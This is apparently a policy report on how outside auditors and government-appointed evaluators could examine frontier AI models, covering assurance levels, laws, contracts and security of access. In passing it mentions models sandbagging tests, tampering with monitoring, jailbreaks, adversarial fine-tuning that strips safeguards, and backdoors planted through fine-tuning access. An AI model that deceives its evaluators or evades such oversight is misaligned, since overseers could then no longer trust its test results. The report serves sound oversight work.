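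No audit can rule out every problem, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence to place in an audit's verdict. Each level includes the access provided at the levels below it.

| Level | Time | Access to models | Access to the company | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Prompts to several versions, chain of thought, word probabilities, safety filters on or off | Written statements, organization chart, interviews with key staff | Any deliberate concealment |
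| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box access to key systems, with all safeguards removable, and samples of training and test logs | Safety and governance records, some training data, past incidents, records of computing use, interviews across departments | Hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, with continuous monitoring, full training data and detailed computing logs | Authority to examine any system, process or decision, and to see internal messages about safety | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
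| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure, inspection of weights and of the settings in use | Several audit teams with full access, short-notice inspections of buildings | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1, an auditor largely relies on what the company tells it. It might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself, so it could repeat the company's tests and confirm that staff followed the release procedure. AAL-4 is for cases where the auditor must assume the company is trying to cheat, and Brundage and colleagues borrow from arms control to describe it.

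They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment.

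The levels leave some doubt about how much access auditors would have when testing for deception. Full white-box access begins only at AAL-3, yet AAL-2 auditors are supposed to use a model's internals to look for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test). Anthropic suppressed Mythos Preview's awareness of being tested, which an auditor could not do if AAL-2 came to mean gray-box tools alone. A contract for an AAL-2 audit would therefore need to specify access to the model's internal activity.

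### Why private auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose that government set minimum requirements for auditors, accredit or supervise them, and punish negligent work, with financial auditing as the model. Their reasons for leaving the audits themselves to private organizations, and those in the other proposals, vary in strength.

The most familiar argument for private evaluators is about skill. Most governments struggle to hire and keep enough people who understand frontier models, while private evaluators can specialize, as Apollo Research has done with deception. A lead auditor could also bring in subcontractors for biology or computer security. But Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that testing by UK AISI and its American counterpart revealed safety problems that developers fixed before release, so these governments can evidently hire some capable staff. Still, they may not be able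 to hire enough to evaluate every developer, and most governments may not be able to do such testing at all.

Private organizations may also move faster. An audit can become misleading within days or weeks if the developer changes the system, so Brundage and colleagues want automated monitoring of fast-changing parts and new reviews after major releases or incidents. The need for speed favors private evaluators more in continuous oversight of a whole company than in occasional tests before release. An agency has a chance of keeping up with those tests because there are few leading models.

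Competition between methods is the benefit closest to Hadfield and Clark's original argument. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* adds that AI agents could greatly increase what a small team can do, so new organizations may find untried ways of governing. If one agency does all the testing, every developer's safety case may have the same blind spot. Several evaluators using different methods are less likely to all miss the same problem, but this benefit depends on somebody comparing their results. If each developer hires one evaluator and no other evaluator sees the model, competition mainly gives developers a choice of tests.

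Private evaluators' ability to work across borders has been tested less. An evaluator with licenses in several countries could examine a model once and send its findings to each government, which would spare developers repeated tests and help governments that have no institute of their own. But the evaluator may not be able to share its most sensitive results. An American evaluator that used classified information to judge a biological risk could not simply pass its evidence to the European Commission, and European officials might not accept its judgment without that evidence.

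Brundage and colleagues also value auditors' independence from the state. Governments already regulate AI, enforce the law and make national security policy, and having them conduct the audits as well would concentrate power over AI in one institution. Private auditors have different incentives from governments and fail in different ways. Licensing makes auditors less independent, because officials could threaten to revoke their licenses. A regulatory market would need rules on when the government may revoke a license, and a way for auditors to appeal.

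These arguments apply least to the most demanding audits. Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors carry out most audits, but they think the highest level, AAL-4, would probably need government involvement for legitimacy, enforcement and access to national security information. For that level, they propose something closer to a joint arrangement.

### What Illinois requires

Illinois has gone furthest in making private audits compulsory. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the law requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028 or 90 days after the developer first meets that definition, whichever is later.

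The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version than the one Pritzker signed, defines a large frontier developer as a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with its affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the year before. The developer picks and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must be competent and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, but it doesn't need a government license.

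The auditor may see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the law. To protect secrets, the developer can make the auditor read documents on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. The law does not mention access to the model itself. An auditor could argue that it needs to test a model to check a claim about safeguards, but the developer could reply that a model is not "material."

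The audit's purpose makes a narrow reading more likely. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls and determine whether the developer has complied with the law, which chiefly requires it to publish and follow its own safety framework. A developer with a weak framework could pass by following it. Private auditors will therefore get a good deal of outside-the-box access under the Illinois law, but perhaps no gray-box or white-box access.

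Illinois also omits two of the public functions in Hadfield and Clark's design, licensing auditors and setting a safety outcome for them to achieve. The state also has limited ability to check the auditors' work. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy and send the redacted copy to the state, but no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes. Under the engrossed text, failing to have an audit could cost a developer up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that, and passing one would not relieve it of its duties under other laws.

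Even a requirement this limited was difficult to pass elsewhere. New York's legislature originally included a similar audit requirement in its RAISE Act, but *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that it was dropped after months of negotiations in which industry had a strong influence.

### The White House accord and the federal role

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. Under it, companies that train and deploy frontier models are to have four layers of control. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the first is internal monitoring of models' capabilities and alignment, and the second is an internal team that checks the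 monitoring.

In the third layer, each company will work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. In the fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives the auditors' reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. Measuring what a model can do is only one way for the outside auditor to check the company's controls, and the clause does not specify what level of access the auditor gets.

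The accord gives government almost no role in evaluations, so it isn't an example of private evaluation under government oversight. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method. The companies will meet to develop standards themselves, and the text says only that it "may make sense" to put the measures into law eventually. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

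Two weeks later, Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, described a larger role for government. "We're not just going to sit around and wait for the companies," he said in an October 12 interview reported by MeriTalk. He suggested that independent auditors could report to company boards while officials could still verify compliance and take enforcement action. This arrangement would add public enforcement to the accord's third and fourth layers. But the ideas were only under consideration, and officials would also need access to a model to verify an auditor's findings about it.

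Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would give the state more power than either. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), called for embedded evaluators, who would work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and broader control over the pace of development.

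In that plan, outside evaluators would collect evidence, and the government would make their evaluations mandatory and decide how to act on the evidence. It could block risky training. The law would also require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This division of labor is sensible because evaluators can measure a danger but have no democratic mandate to decide how much of it the public should accept.

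Anthropic has started embedded evaluation without waiting for a law. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, Accenture partner for independent frontier AI evaluation* reports that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Evaluators from Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will be able to watch models in training, follow decisions about them and speak to employees. As described, this access is much closer to AAL-3 than to the week or so that outsiders had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for now but wants government or pooled funding in the long run.

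### Would evaluators compete to be lenient?

If developers can choose their evaluators, they may choose the most lenient ones, and evaluators who want the work will know this. Hadfield and Clark rely on licensing to address the problem, so an evaluator that lowers its standards to win customers should lose its license. This works only if the government notices the lower standards, which is difficult when the outcome to avoid is a rare catastrophe.

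Brundage and colleagues therefore add other safeguards. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms, so that a company could not shop around for favorable ones. People moving between developers and auditors would have to wait before starting the new job. If a company refused access without good reason, the auditor would draw an adverse conclusion. A nonprofit modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American public companies, would oversee the auditors. The government would approve its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

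Evaluators have proposed rules of their own. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and others working in the field ask that developers not own or govern the organizations that evaluate them, that evaluators have no other significant business with the developer, and that no payment depend on the evaluators' findings. The condition about other business would be demanding for Accenture, a large consulting firm that helps clients deploy new technology. The letter also asks each developer to admit several evaluators and let them say publicly where they disagree.

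Giving several evaluators access to a model is probably more useful than restricting how the developer pays them. Illinois forbids fees that depend on the result, but an auditor on a fixed annual fee still wants its contract renewed. If three evaluators examine the same model and can publish their disagreements, a lenient one risks embarrassment when another finds what it missed. But the developer would still choose all three, and could decline to rehire a harsh one.

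Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who get most of their revenue from a few large clients. At AAL-2 and above, they would require accredited AI auditors to diversify their income, but an organization that audits only frontier developers can't diversify very far because there are only a handful of them. At AAL-3, where full white-box access begins, they would require the money to come from someone other than the company under audit. A private evaluator with the deepest access would therefore need another source of funds, such as a levy on developers that the government or a neutral body distributes.

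## The case for contractors appointed by government

A government that distributes the money for evaluations can also choose who receives it. The government, or a neutral body under it, would appoint and pay private experts to test the model. These contractors could write a harsh report about a developer without losing that developer's business, and the government could draw on experts it may be unable to hire as staff.

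California has begun to regulate evaluators without changing who pays them. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law that sets standards for independent verification organizations and another that creates a registry of evaluators, which may help developers find qualified ones. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who was behind both laws, pointed out in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they test, which can create a conflict of interest.

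The EU and the UK already pay outside experts to help them evaluate models. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a nonprofit that develops science policy, has published two proposals for doing so.

### Article 92 of the EU AI Act

The EU has gone furthest in giving appointed contractors legal backing. Article 92 of the AI Act and its implementing regulation let the European Commission appoint experts to evaluate a model with the same access that the developer's employees have. A "qualified alert" from the AI Office's scientific panel can prompt an evaluation of a systemic risk. Before any evaluation, the AI Office must consult the European AI Board, which is made up of member states' representatives.

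According to the European Commission's consolidated text of the article, a request for access must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the fines for refusing. Under Article 101, those fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Before making a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. This could make a formal evaluation unnecessary. It also helps officials learn what to ask for, since they can't demand a particular log or model version if they don't know it exists.

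The European Commission can choose its experts from the scientific panel or from outside it. It appointed the panel's members for two-year terms (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Members may not work for a model provider or have a contract with one during their term, and their declarations of interest are public (Agence Europe, *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*). Outside experts must meet the AI Act's general criteria for panel members, which cover expertise, independence from providers and the ability to work objectively.

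The Commission has good reason to want outside help, because its evaluation unit had only 36 staff in late July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If developers' answers to its first requests for information are insufficient, the AI Office can move on to an Article 92 evaluation (Mondaq).

How soon it will do so is partly a political choice. In an interview for *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), a Commission official promised "constructive dialogue" with developers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French nonprofit working on AI risk, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years, and urged the Commission to use its powers early.

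### The AI Office's contracts

The AI Office started buying technical help before it could enforce the rules. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice has six lots. Five cover particular risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; hacking; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and "sociotechnical" risks, which come from the way models affect society. The sixth is for software, cloud support and methods for testing AI agents.

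The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* listed the tender's value as €9.08 million when it first described it, and licitatia.ro's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a July 2025 listing, gave €9.33 million. If the Commission split the money evenly, each lot would get about €1.5 million, enough to pay about three people for three years at the top rate UK AISI offers its specialists, before any other costs.

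FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organization, won the CBRN lot. According to FAR.AI's *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), its partners are SaferAI and SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and its subcontractors are GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp. The work will last three years. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the manipulation lot, where it will red-team models by trying to make them misbehave. The consultancy Technopolis Group won the sociotechnical work. It had already helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice, so it is helping to build tests that support the enforcement of rules it helped write.

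For each risk, contractors run workshops with the AI Office to work out how harm might occur and where to set the danger thresholds. They then develop tests that only the Commission will hold, fit existing public tests into the same framework and write a standard procedure for reporting results. On request, they run more complicated evaluations, such as uplift studies, which compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model's help.

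Keeping the tests private makes them harder to cheat, since a developer can't prepare a model for questions it has never seen. But running a test would send its questions to the developer's servers, and the developer could then read them in its logs. The Commission's power to have logging switched off is therefore important.

Under their contract, FAR.AI and its partners can build tests and help the AI Office interpret results, but winning one of these contracts is not an appointment under Article 92. The Commission would probably have to check their independence and appoint them separately before they could evaluate a closed model on its behalf with the access that Article 92 provides.

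### How UK AISI commissions outside testers

UK AISI has its own technical staff and uses contractors to extend what they can do. In October 2024 it awarded Smarter Society a £2.3 million contract to administer a fund for outside evaluations. According to Contracts Finder (2025), a government procurement site, the institute wanted to "massively increase" the number of tests it could run. In July 2025 Rethink Priorities UK won a £5 million contract for research and evaluation work on models' hacking abilities and autonomy. Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) gives the initial estimate as £2.5 million.

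For UK AISI's tests in chemistry and biology, suppliers write the questions and marking schemes, provide experts whose scores serve as a comparison, and grade answers. UK AISI gives them detailed guidance on each piece of work, according to Stotles' *AISI ChemBio*, a copy of the tender.

Pattern Labs, a US-based security company, worked more closely with the models. It was to write code for new attacks on models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, and for defenses against them, under a six-month contract that began in September 2024 and was worth almost £460,000. PublicTechnology reports that the attacks were likely to include adversarial fine-tuning, in which an attacker trains a model further to undo its safeguards. Pattern Labs spent the first month agreeing the scope with UK AISI's researchers and then met one of them every week. In October 2024, Faculty, a British AI company, won a £298,630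 contract to map the weak points and safeguards of closed models, according to Contracts Finder (2024).

These arrangements resemble one of the options for developing tests compared in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues. A government institute could develop a test alone, develop it jointly with contracted experts, give grants to independent groups, or leave the work to AI companies. Joint development brings in specialists, keeps oversight fairly easy and can still use classified information, but it takes a lot of resources and coordination. Grants encourage more experiments and help new evaluators get started, but quality control is weaker. UK AISI has used both approaches, closely supervising firms like Pattern Labs and using a separate fund to bring in more outside tests.

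The British contracts are better evidence for having contractors develop tests than for giving them deep access. Most of the work produced tests, attack methods or advice for UK AISI to use. UK AISI also can't give contractors access that it lacks itself, and The Star reports that its researchers do not receive information about how top models are trained. The Commission can demand that information and let an appointed expert see it.

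### A clearinghouse for assigning auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) would put a federal body between developers and their auditors. The clearinghouse, proposed by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, would oversee auditing firms, accredit those that met minimum standards, use industry fees to support new and established firms, and assign auditors to audits. Developers would still bear the cost, but they could not give the work to whichever firm seemed friendliest.

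Assigning auditors weakens their incentive to be lenient, which accreditation alone leaves in place. An auditor whose next assignment comes from the clearinghouse has more reason to impress it. Some evidence for this comes from a field trial in India in which researchers randomly assigned environmental auditors to factories and paid them from a central pool.

The fees would also give evaluators a steadier income. Philanthropic donations have helped fund them so far, but Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls these donations unpredictable. A small firm may be reluctant to hire an expensive specialist in model internals if it depends on a grant that could end in a year. Pooled fees could pay for that hire if the clearinghouse committed the money for long enough.

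The main weakness is that developers would choose whether to join the fee structure. If they could also leave easily, a developer that disliked its auditor could quit, and the clearinghouse might hesitate to assign a demanding firm to its largest contributor. Government could reduce this risk by making membership compulsory or tying it to something developers want, such as federal contracts.

Garcia and Siegel Singh would rather have the government oversee private auditors than rely on an independent testing agency, partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. But a federal clearinghouse would be open to some of the same political pressure, since whoever controlled it could influence which firms were accredited and which models they examined. Publishing the rules for assigning firms, or choosing randomly among qualified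 ones, would leave less room for favoritism.

### Federally funded research centers

FAS's October 2026 proposal would rely on organizations that the US government already uses. Mingyan Liu suggests that the Defense Department designate federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) as assessors under Executive Order 14409. Universities and other private organizations run these centers under long-term agreements with federal agencies. Liu's candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and centers run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses.

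As the Federation of American Scientists explains, federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) already have secure facilities, technical staff and experience in both AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. Federal procurement rules also suit deep-access evaluation well, because they allow FFRDCs more access to sensitive and proprietary data than an ordinary contractor gets, and in return require them to act objectively and avoid conflicts of interest.

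The centers would assess models, and federal agencies with the necessary clearances would make the final decision. Liu takes this division from FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud services, in which an outside assessor tests a service's security and officials decide whether to authorize it. Liu's centers would be more independent than FedRAMP assessors, who are normally hired by the cloud companies they assess.

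Liu accepts that adding an assessor would take time and money but considers both manageable because the centers are already under contract. The time may be harder to manage, because FedRAMP approvals have often taken many months and developers in the executive order's voluntary scheme would provide a model for up to 30 days. A center would need to have its tests, computing power and cleared staff ready before the model arrived.

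FFRDCs would also be more independent of developers than of the government. The NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and the NSA is part of the Defense Department. The assessors would therefore be checking the work of the department that funds them. They could still catch technical errors, which is Liu's main concern, but they might be less willing to contradict an agency they depended on. A second sponsoring agency would help, as would letting the centers publish unclassified summaries of disagreements.

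### What a government can legally hand over

American law limits contractors' role by reserving "inherently governmental functions" for federal employees. The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 applies this term to work "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must do it. The term covers using discretion in applying government authority and making value judgments in decisions for the government. It normally excludes gathering information for officials and giving them advice or recommendations.

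Contractors can still do a good deal of the work. A firm can run a test for an agency and recommend that it restrict a model, as long as an official makes the decision. A 2011 policy letter from the Office of Federal Procurement Policy also allowed contractors to develop options if officials could override them, and required agencies to keep enough skilled employees to supervise work that comes close to what only officials may do.

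The US Constitution sets a separate limit on giving public power to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set hours and wages for their competitors. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it allowed private boards to propose coal prices because a public commission had authority over them. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court used similar reasoning to uphold a telecommunications fund that a private company helps administer. The company prepares financial projections, but the Federal Communications Commission makes the decisions.

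The law is less settled when a private body starts an investigation or imposes a penalty and the agency reviews the matter only afterwards. Federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether a private authority may enforce horse-racing rules in this way, and in 2025 the Supreme Court sent the cases back for reconsideration. A contractor that could order an AI developer to hand over model weights would face similar doubts. It would be safer for an agency to issue the order and name the contractor as its representative.

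EU law has its own limit on delegation, the Meroni doctrine, which comes from a 1958 judgment of the Court of Justice. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two private-law bodies run a scheme to even out scrap metal prices. The Court held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if it can supervise their use against objective criteria, but may not delegate discretion so wide that it amounts to making policy. In 2014 the Court applied the doctrine less strictly and allowed the EU's financial markets regulator to restrict short selling under specified conditions. That regulator is a public agency, so the decision gives less support for delegating to private contractors.

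The effect of these rules depends on the stage of the evaluation. The table shows how they apply to a test of whether a model helps people make a biological weapon.

| Step | What it involves | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing | Writing tasks, designing the study and proposing a danger threshold | Contractors can do this, but officials should approve the threshold | Contractors can do this, but the Commission should adopt the threshold itself |
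| Collecting | Running the study on a version without safeguards and inspecting company records | Contractors can do this, but officials should issue any order for access | Appointed experts can do this with access that the Commission has demanded |
| Judging | Interpreting the result and deciding whether the developer must act | Contractors can interpret and recommend, but officials must decide | Experts can interpret and advise, but the Commission decides on measures under Article 93 |

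Judging the results is the hardest step to delegate because it combines a technical question with a public one. Suppose a study finds that volunteers using the model complete more steps toward growing a dangerous microbe than volunteers without it. A contractor can estimate the size and uncertainty of that effect. But deciding whether the danger justifies keeping the model off the market also means weighing possible deaths against the benefits people would lose, and the contractor has no special authority to make that choice.

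Officials could delegate judging more easily if they had a precise threshold. If they decided that a model must not raise the success rate by more than a certain amount, a contractor could check the result against that number, much as a laboratory checks drinking water for lead. But AI evaluation has few thresholds that precise, and people disagree about how well any test predicts real attacks.

An official may sign a decision that a contractor has mostly made. If a firm proposes the threshold, designs and runs the test, and reports that the model has failed, the official has little to do except agree. The AI Office's contracts come close to this at the development stage because contractors help produce the thresholds. The Commission can keep control of the decision by adopting the thresholds itself, but its staff must understand them well enough to reject a bad one. Thurnherr and colleagues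 point out that interpreting a result can require detailed knowledge of how the test was developed. Officials who will judge the results should therefore help develop the tests.

In Britain the legal question is less pressing because UK AISI doesn't issue binding verdicts. It would become important if Parliament gave the institute power to block a release.

### Procurement, suppliers and conflicts of interest

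Buying expertise can take longer than developing a new model. The AI Office's tender was open by July 10, 2025, and FAR.AI announced its selection on February 2, 2026, almost seven months later. UK AISI has sometimes moved much faster by using a list of approved suppliers. Bids to run its evaluation fund closed on October 9, 2024, and the contract started 12 days later. Governments could avoid much of this delay by approving contractors in advance and calling on them when a model arrives. Both the AI Office's on-demand services and Liu's use of existing FFRDCs follow this approach.

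Dependence on a few suppliers is harder to avoid. In 2023 the British government gave Faculty a £487,325 contract without competition because, according to Find Tender's *AI Safety Research Services* (2023), technical reasons meant no other firm could supply the service. Two years later, UK AISI paid SaferAI £63,542.92 to review its methods for assessing risk, after receiving one bid. Find Tender's *Justification* (2025) again explains the award by a lack of competition for technical reasons.

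The same organizations also work for both the US and the EU. SecureBio had won a contract from the American testing center before it joined the EU consortium (SecureBio, 2026). Its experience presumably makes it a better contractor for both. But if its biological tests miss a danger, American and European officials could both overlook it.

The market appears to be growing. UK AISI received 18 bids for the work that went to Rethink Priorities, 13 of them from small or medium-sized firms. More government contracts would presumably attract more suppliers, although firms that can write hacking tests can't necessarily inspect a model's internal activity. Governments could also divide the work so that no single firm's departure stopped it. UK AISI has already needed a short-term contract to avoid interrupting specialist security and program support (Find Tender, *DSIT Continuation of Security Support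 Services*, 2026). That contract wasn't for testing models, but losing a contractor partway through a deep-access evaluation could be just as disruptive.

A government that contracts out too much may lose the ability to tell good work from bad, and economists expect contracting out to go wrong when the buyer cannot judge quality. UK AISI has guarded against this by having its own researchers guide and meet suppliers. Researchers below the senior leadership are paid up to £145,000, which is high for the civil service, and The Star reports that many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there. Appointing contractors therefore lets a government employ fewer specialists, but they need to be just as skilled. A few officials should be able to repeat part of an evaluation, because a contractor that expects somebody to rerun its tests has more reason to be careful.

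Appointed contractors may also work for developers, which weakens the main reason for appointing them. When Pattern Labs was working for UK AISI, its website promoted its services to labs that wanted to prevent theft and misuse of their work. Faculty, which has also worked for UK AISI and now belongs to Accenture, is to evaluate Anthropic's models from inside Anthropic, which will pay for the work. Even a contractor that refuses developers' money can have other interests. While SaferAI was part of a consortium that advises the AI Office, it helped organize a public letter urging the Commission to use its enforcement powers.

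A complete ban on working for developers would exclude some of the people with the most experience of frontier models and worsen the shortage of suppliers. EU rules bar panel members from having contracts with model providers during their term, but for evaluators appointed under Article 92, they only require the Commission to consider any such contracts from at least the previous 12 months. A reasonable compromise would be to let a firm with developer clients help write tests, where others can check its work, but not collect evidence on a client's model or advise on the verdict.

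## Who can be trusted with sensitive information

Evaluators with deep access learn sensitive information that others could misuse, and Stein and colleagues treat this as a reason to give the work to public bodies. The strength of this reason depends on the information, which could be a copy of a model, working instructions for a toxin, a secret about warhead design or a user's private conversation. A leak would harm different people in each case, and an official is not always the safest person to hold the information.

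### Four kinds of sensitive information

A developer's secrets include a model's weights, code and training methods. A leak would hurt the developer first, because a competitor could copy years of work, but it could also hurt the public, because a thief could run the model without safeguards. Officials are slightly better placed than private evaluators to hold these secrets, because an agency doesn't sell AI models or advise companies that do. A contractor with several developers as clients could carry one client's methods to another without meaning to. This matters more for methods than for weights, because evaluators can test a model without having a copy, but they will remember the training methods they read about.

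Dangerous findings show what harm a model can help someone do. Examples include a transcript in which the model corrects a mistake in a plan to grow a pathogen, and a prompt that reliably defeats the model's safeguards. If such findings leaked, the public would suffer most. A jailbreak loses most of its danger once the developer fixes the flaw, but correct instructions for making a weapon stay dangerous. Government can't keep all these findings to itself, because private evaluators already produce them and developers must see them to fix anything. Any evaluator with vetted staff, secure storage and a quick way to warn the developer could hold most of them. Officials and contractors with security clearances are better placed to hold the worst findings, because the government can classify the results and prosecute people who leak them.

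An evaluator may also need classified information to judge a model's answer, such as whether its description of part of a nuclear weapon is correct. A leak of that information would harm the country that holds it, and other countries too if it helped someone build a weapon. Only officials and contractors with clearances can do this work, which excludes most private evaluators.

Usage logs contain personal data, such as questions about an illness or a legal problem, so a leak would harm users. An evaluator might use the logs to check whether people are misusing a model, or whether safeguards that worked in tests also work in practice. Officials are probably the worst choice for this work, since a government can investigate people for what they typed. The developer already has the logs, so it is usually safest to leave them there and let a private evaluator run agreed searches and take away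 only totals. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, also recommend differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that they reveal very little about any one person.

### The RUSI study

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, has studied what could go wrong when outsiders get access to a closed model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on three online workshops in late 2025 and on individual consultations. The 39 experts who took part included evaluators, cybersecurity specialists and staff of frontier developers. Google supported the project.

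The study's main product is a matrix that rates how much each type of access contributes to each security risk. An attacker might steal the model, learn enough to rebuild it, tamper with it, bypass its safeguards or use it as a weapon. Staff might expose information by accident, have their login credentials stolen, or keep their access after the evaluation has ended. A high rating means an attack would be much harder without that type of access. A medium rating means the access makes the attack noticeably easier, and a low rating means it contributes only indirectly.

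| What the evaluator can reach | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and replies | Bypassing safeguards | Theft, weaponization, stolen credentials, lingering access | Rebuilding, accidental exposure |
| Model internals, read only | Theft, accidental exposure | Rebuilding, bypassing safeguards, weaponization, stolen credentials | None |
| Model internals, with power to change them | Tampering, bypassing safeguards, weaponization, lingering access | Theft, accidental exposure, stolen credentials | None |
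| Configuration, such as system prompts | None | Bypassing safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, lingering access | Tampering |
| Training data | Rebuilding, accidental exposure | Tampering, weaponization, stolen credentials | Bypassing safeguards |
| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure | Rebuilding, bypassing safeguards, stolen credentials | Tampering, weaponization |
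| Tools and connections around the model | Lingering access | Bypassing safeguards | None |
| Computing infrastructure | Stolen credentials, lingering access | Theft, tampering, weaponization, accidental exposure | Rebuilding, bypassing safeguards |

The ability to change a model's internals is the riskiest kind of access, because someone who can fine-tune a model can also plant a backdoor in it. Even prompt access carries some risk, since an attacker could collect enough replies to train an imitation of the model. Hurel and colleagues consider prompt access and evaluation results the least risky overall, although configuration looks at least as safe by their own ratings. They describe the ratings as indicative, and some of the threats are still theoretical.

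The study deliberately leaves out government regulators, so it can't show whether officials are safer than private evaluators. But most of the risks, such as password theft, don't depend on who employs the evaluator. The matrix also leaves out the classified knowledge an evaluator might need, which is the biggest difference between officials and ordinary private evaluators.

Hurel and colleagues recommend a shared vocabulary for levels of access, common standards for granting and ending it, and regular revision of the matrix as evidence accumulates. Many of their proposed safeguards are ordinary security practice. A developer would check an evaluator's security before granting access, provide only what the test requires, record the sessions and make credentials expire automatically. The first recommendation in RUSI's own summary of the study is that security concerns should not impede evaluations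 that are critical to safety. This priority is sensible because a developer could otherwise cite security to refuse any test it disliked.

### Access without handing over the weights

Giving outsiders copies of a model can lead to leaks. Hurel and colleagues recount that Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023 without adequately restricting access, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Developers can avoid this by having evaluators work on company premises, through a restricted interface or in a secure computing environment.

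Tlaie and Farrell prefer evaluations on the developer's premises, because the developer keeps control of the weights and training data while evaluators examine the model thoroughly. They think such evaluations are hard to arrange across borders, since governments may suspect foreign inspectors of spying and AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency. They suggest voluntary visits in the meantime. On-site evaluations are easier to arrange when evaluator and developer are in the same country, and Anthropic's plan to host evaluators from Accenture suggests that a willing company can accommodate outside evaluators.

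With a restricted interface, the evaluator works remotely and the model stays on the developer's servers. The interface might return the internal activity of a few chosen layers and let the evaluator alter that activity to see how the model's behavior changes. The developer can limit the type and number of requests so that nobody collects enough information to rebuild the model, but the developer can usually see the evaluator's requests.

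A secure enclave can hide each side's material from the other. It is a protected part of a processor that encrypts data in memory, so that even the company running the machine can't ordinarily read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a procedure that works roughly like this:

1. The developer or the evaluator rents an enclave from a cloud company. Whoever rents it can switch it off but gets no other special powers.
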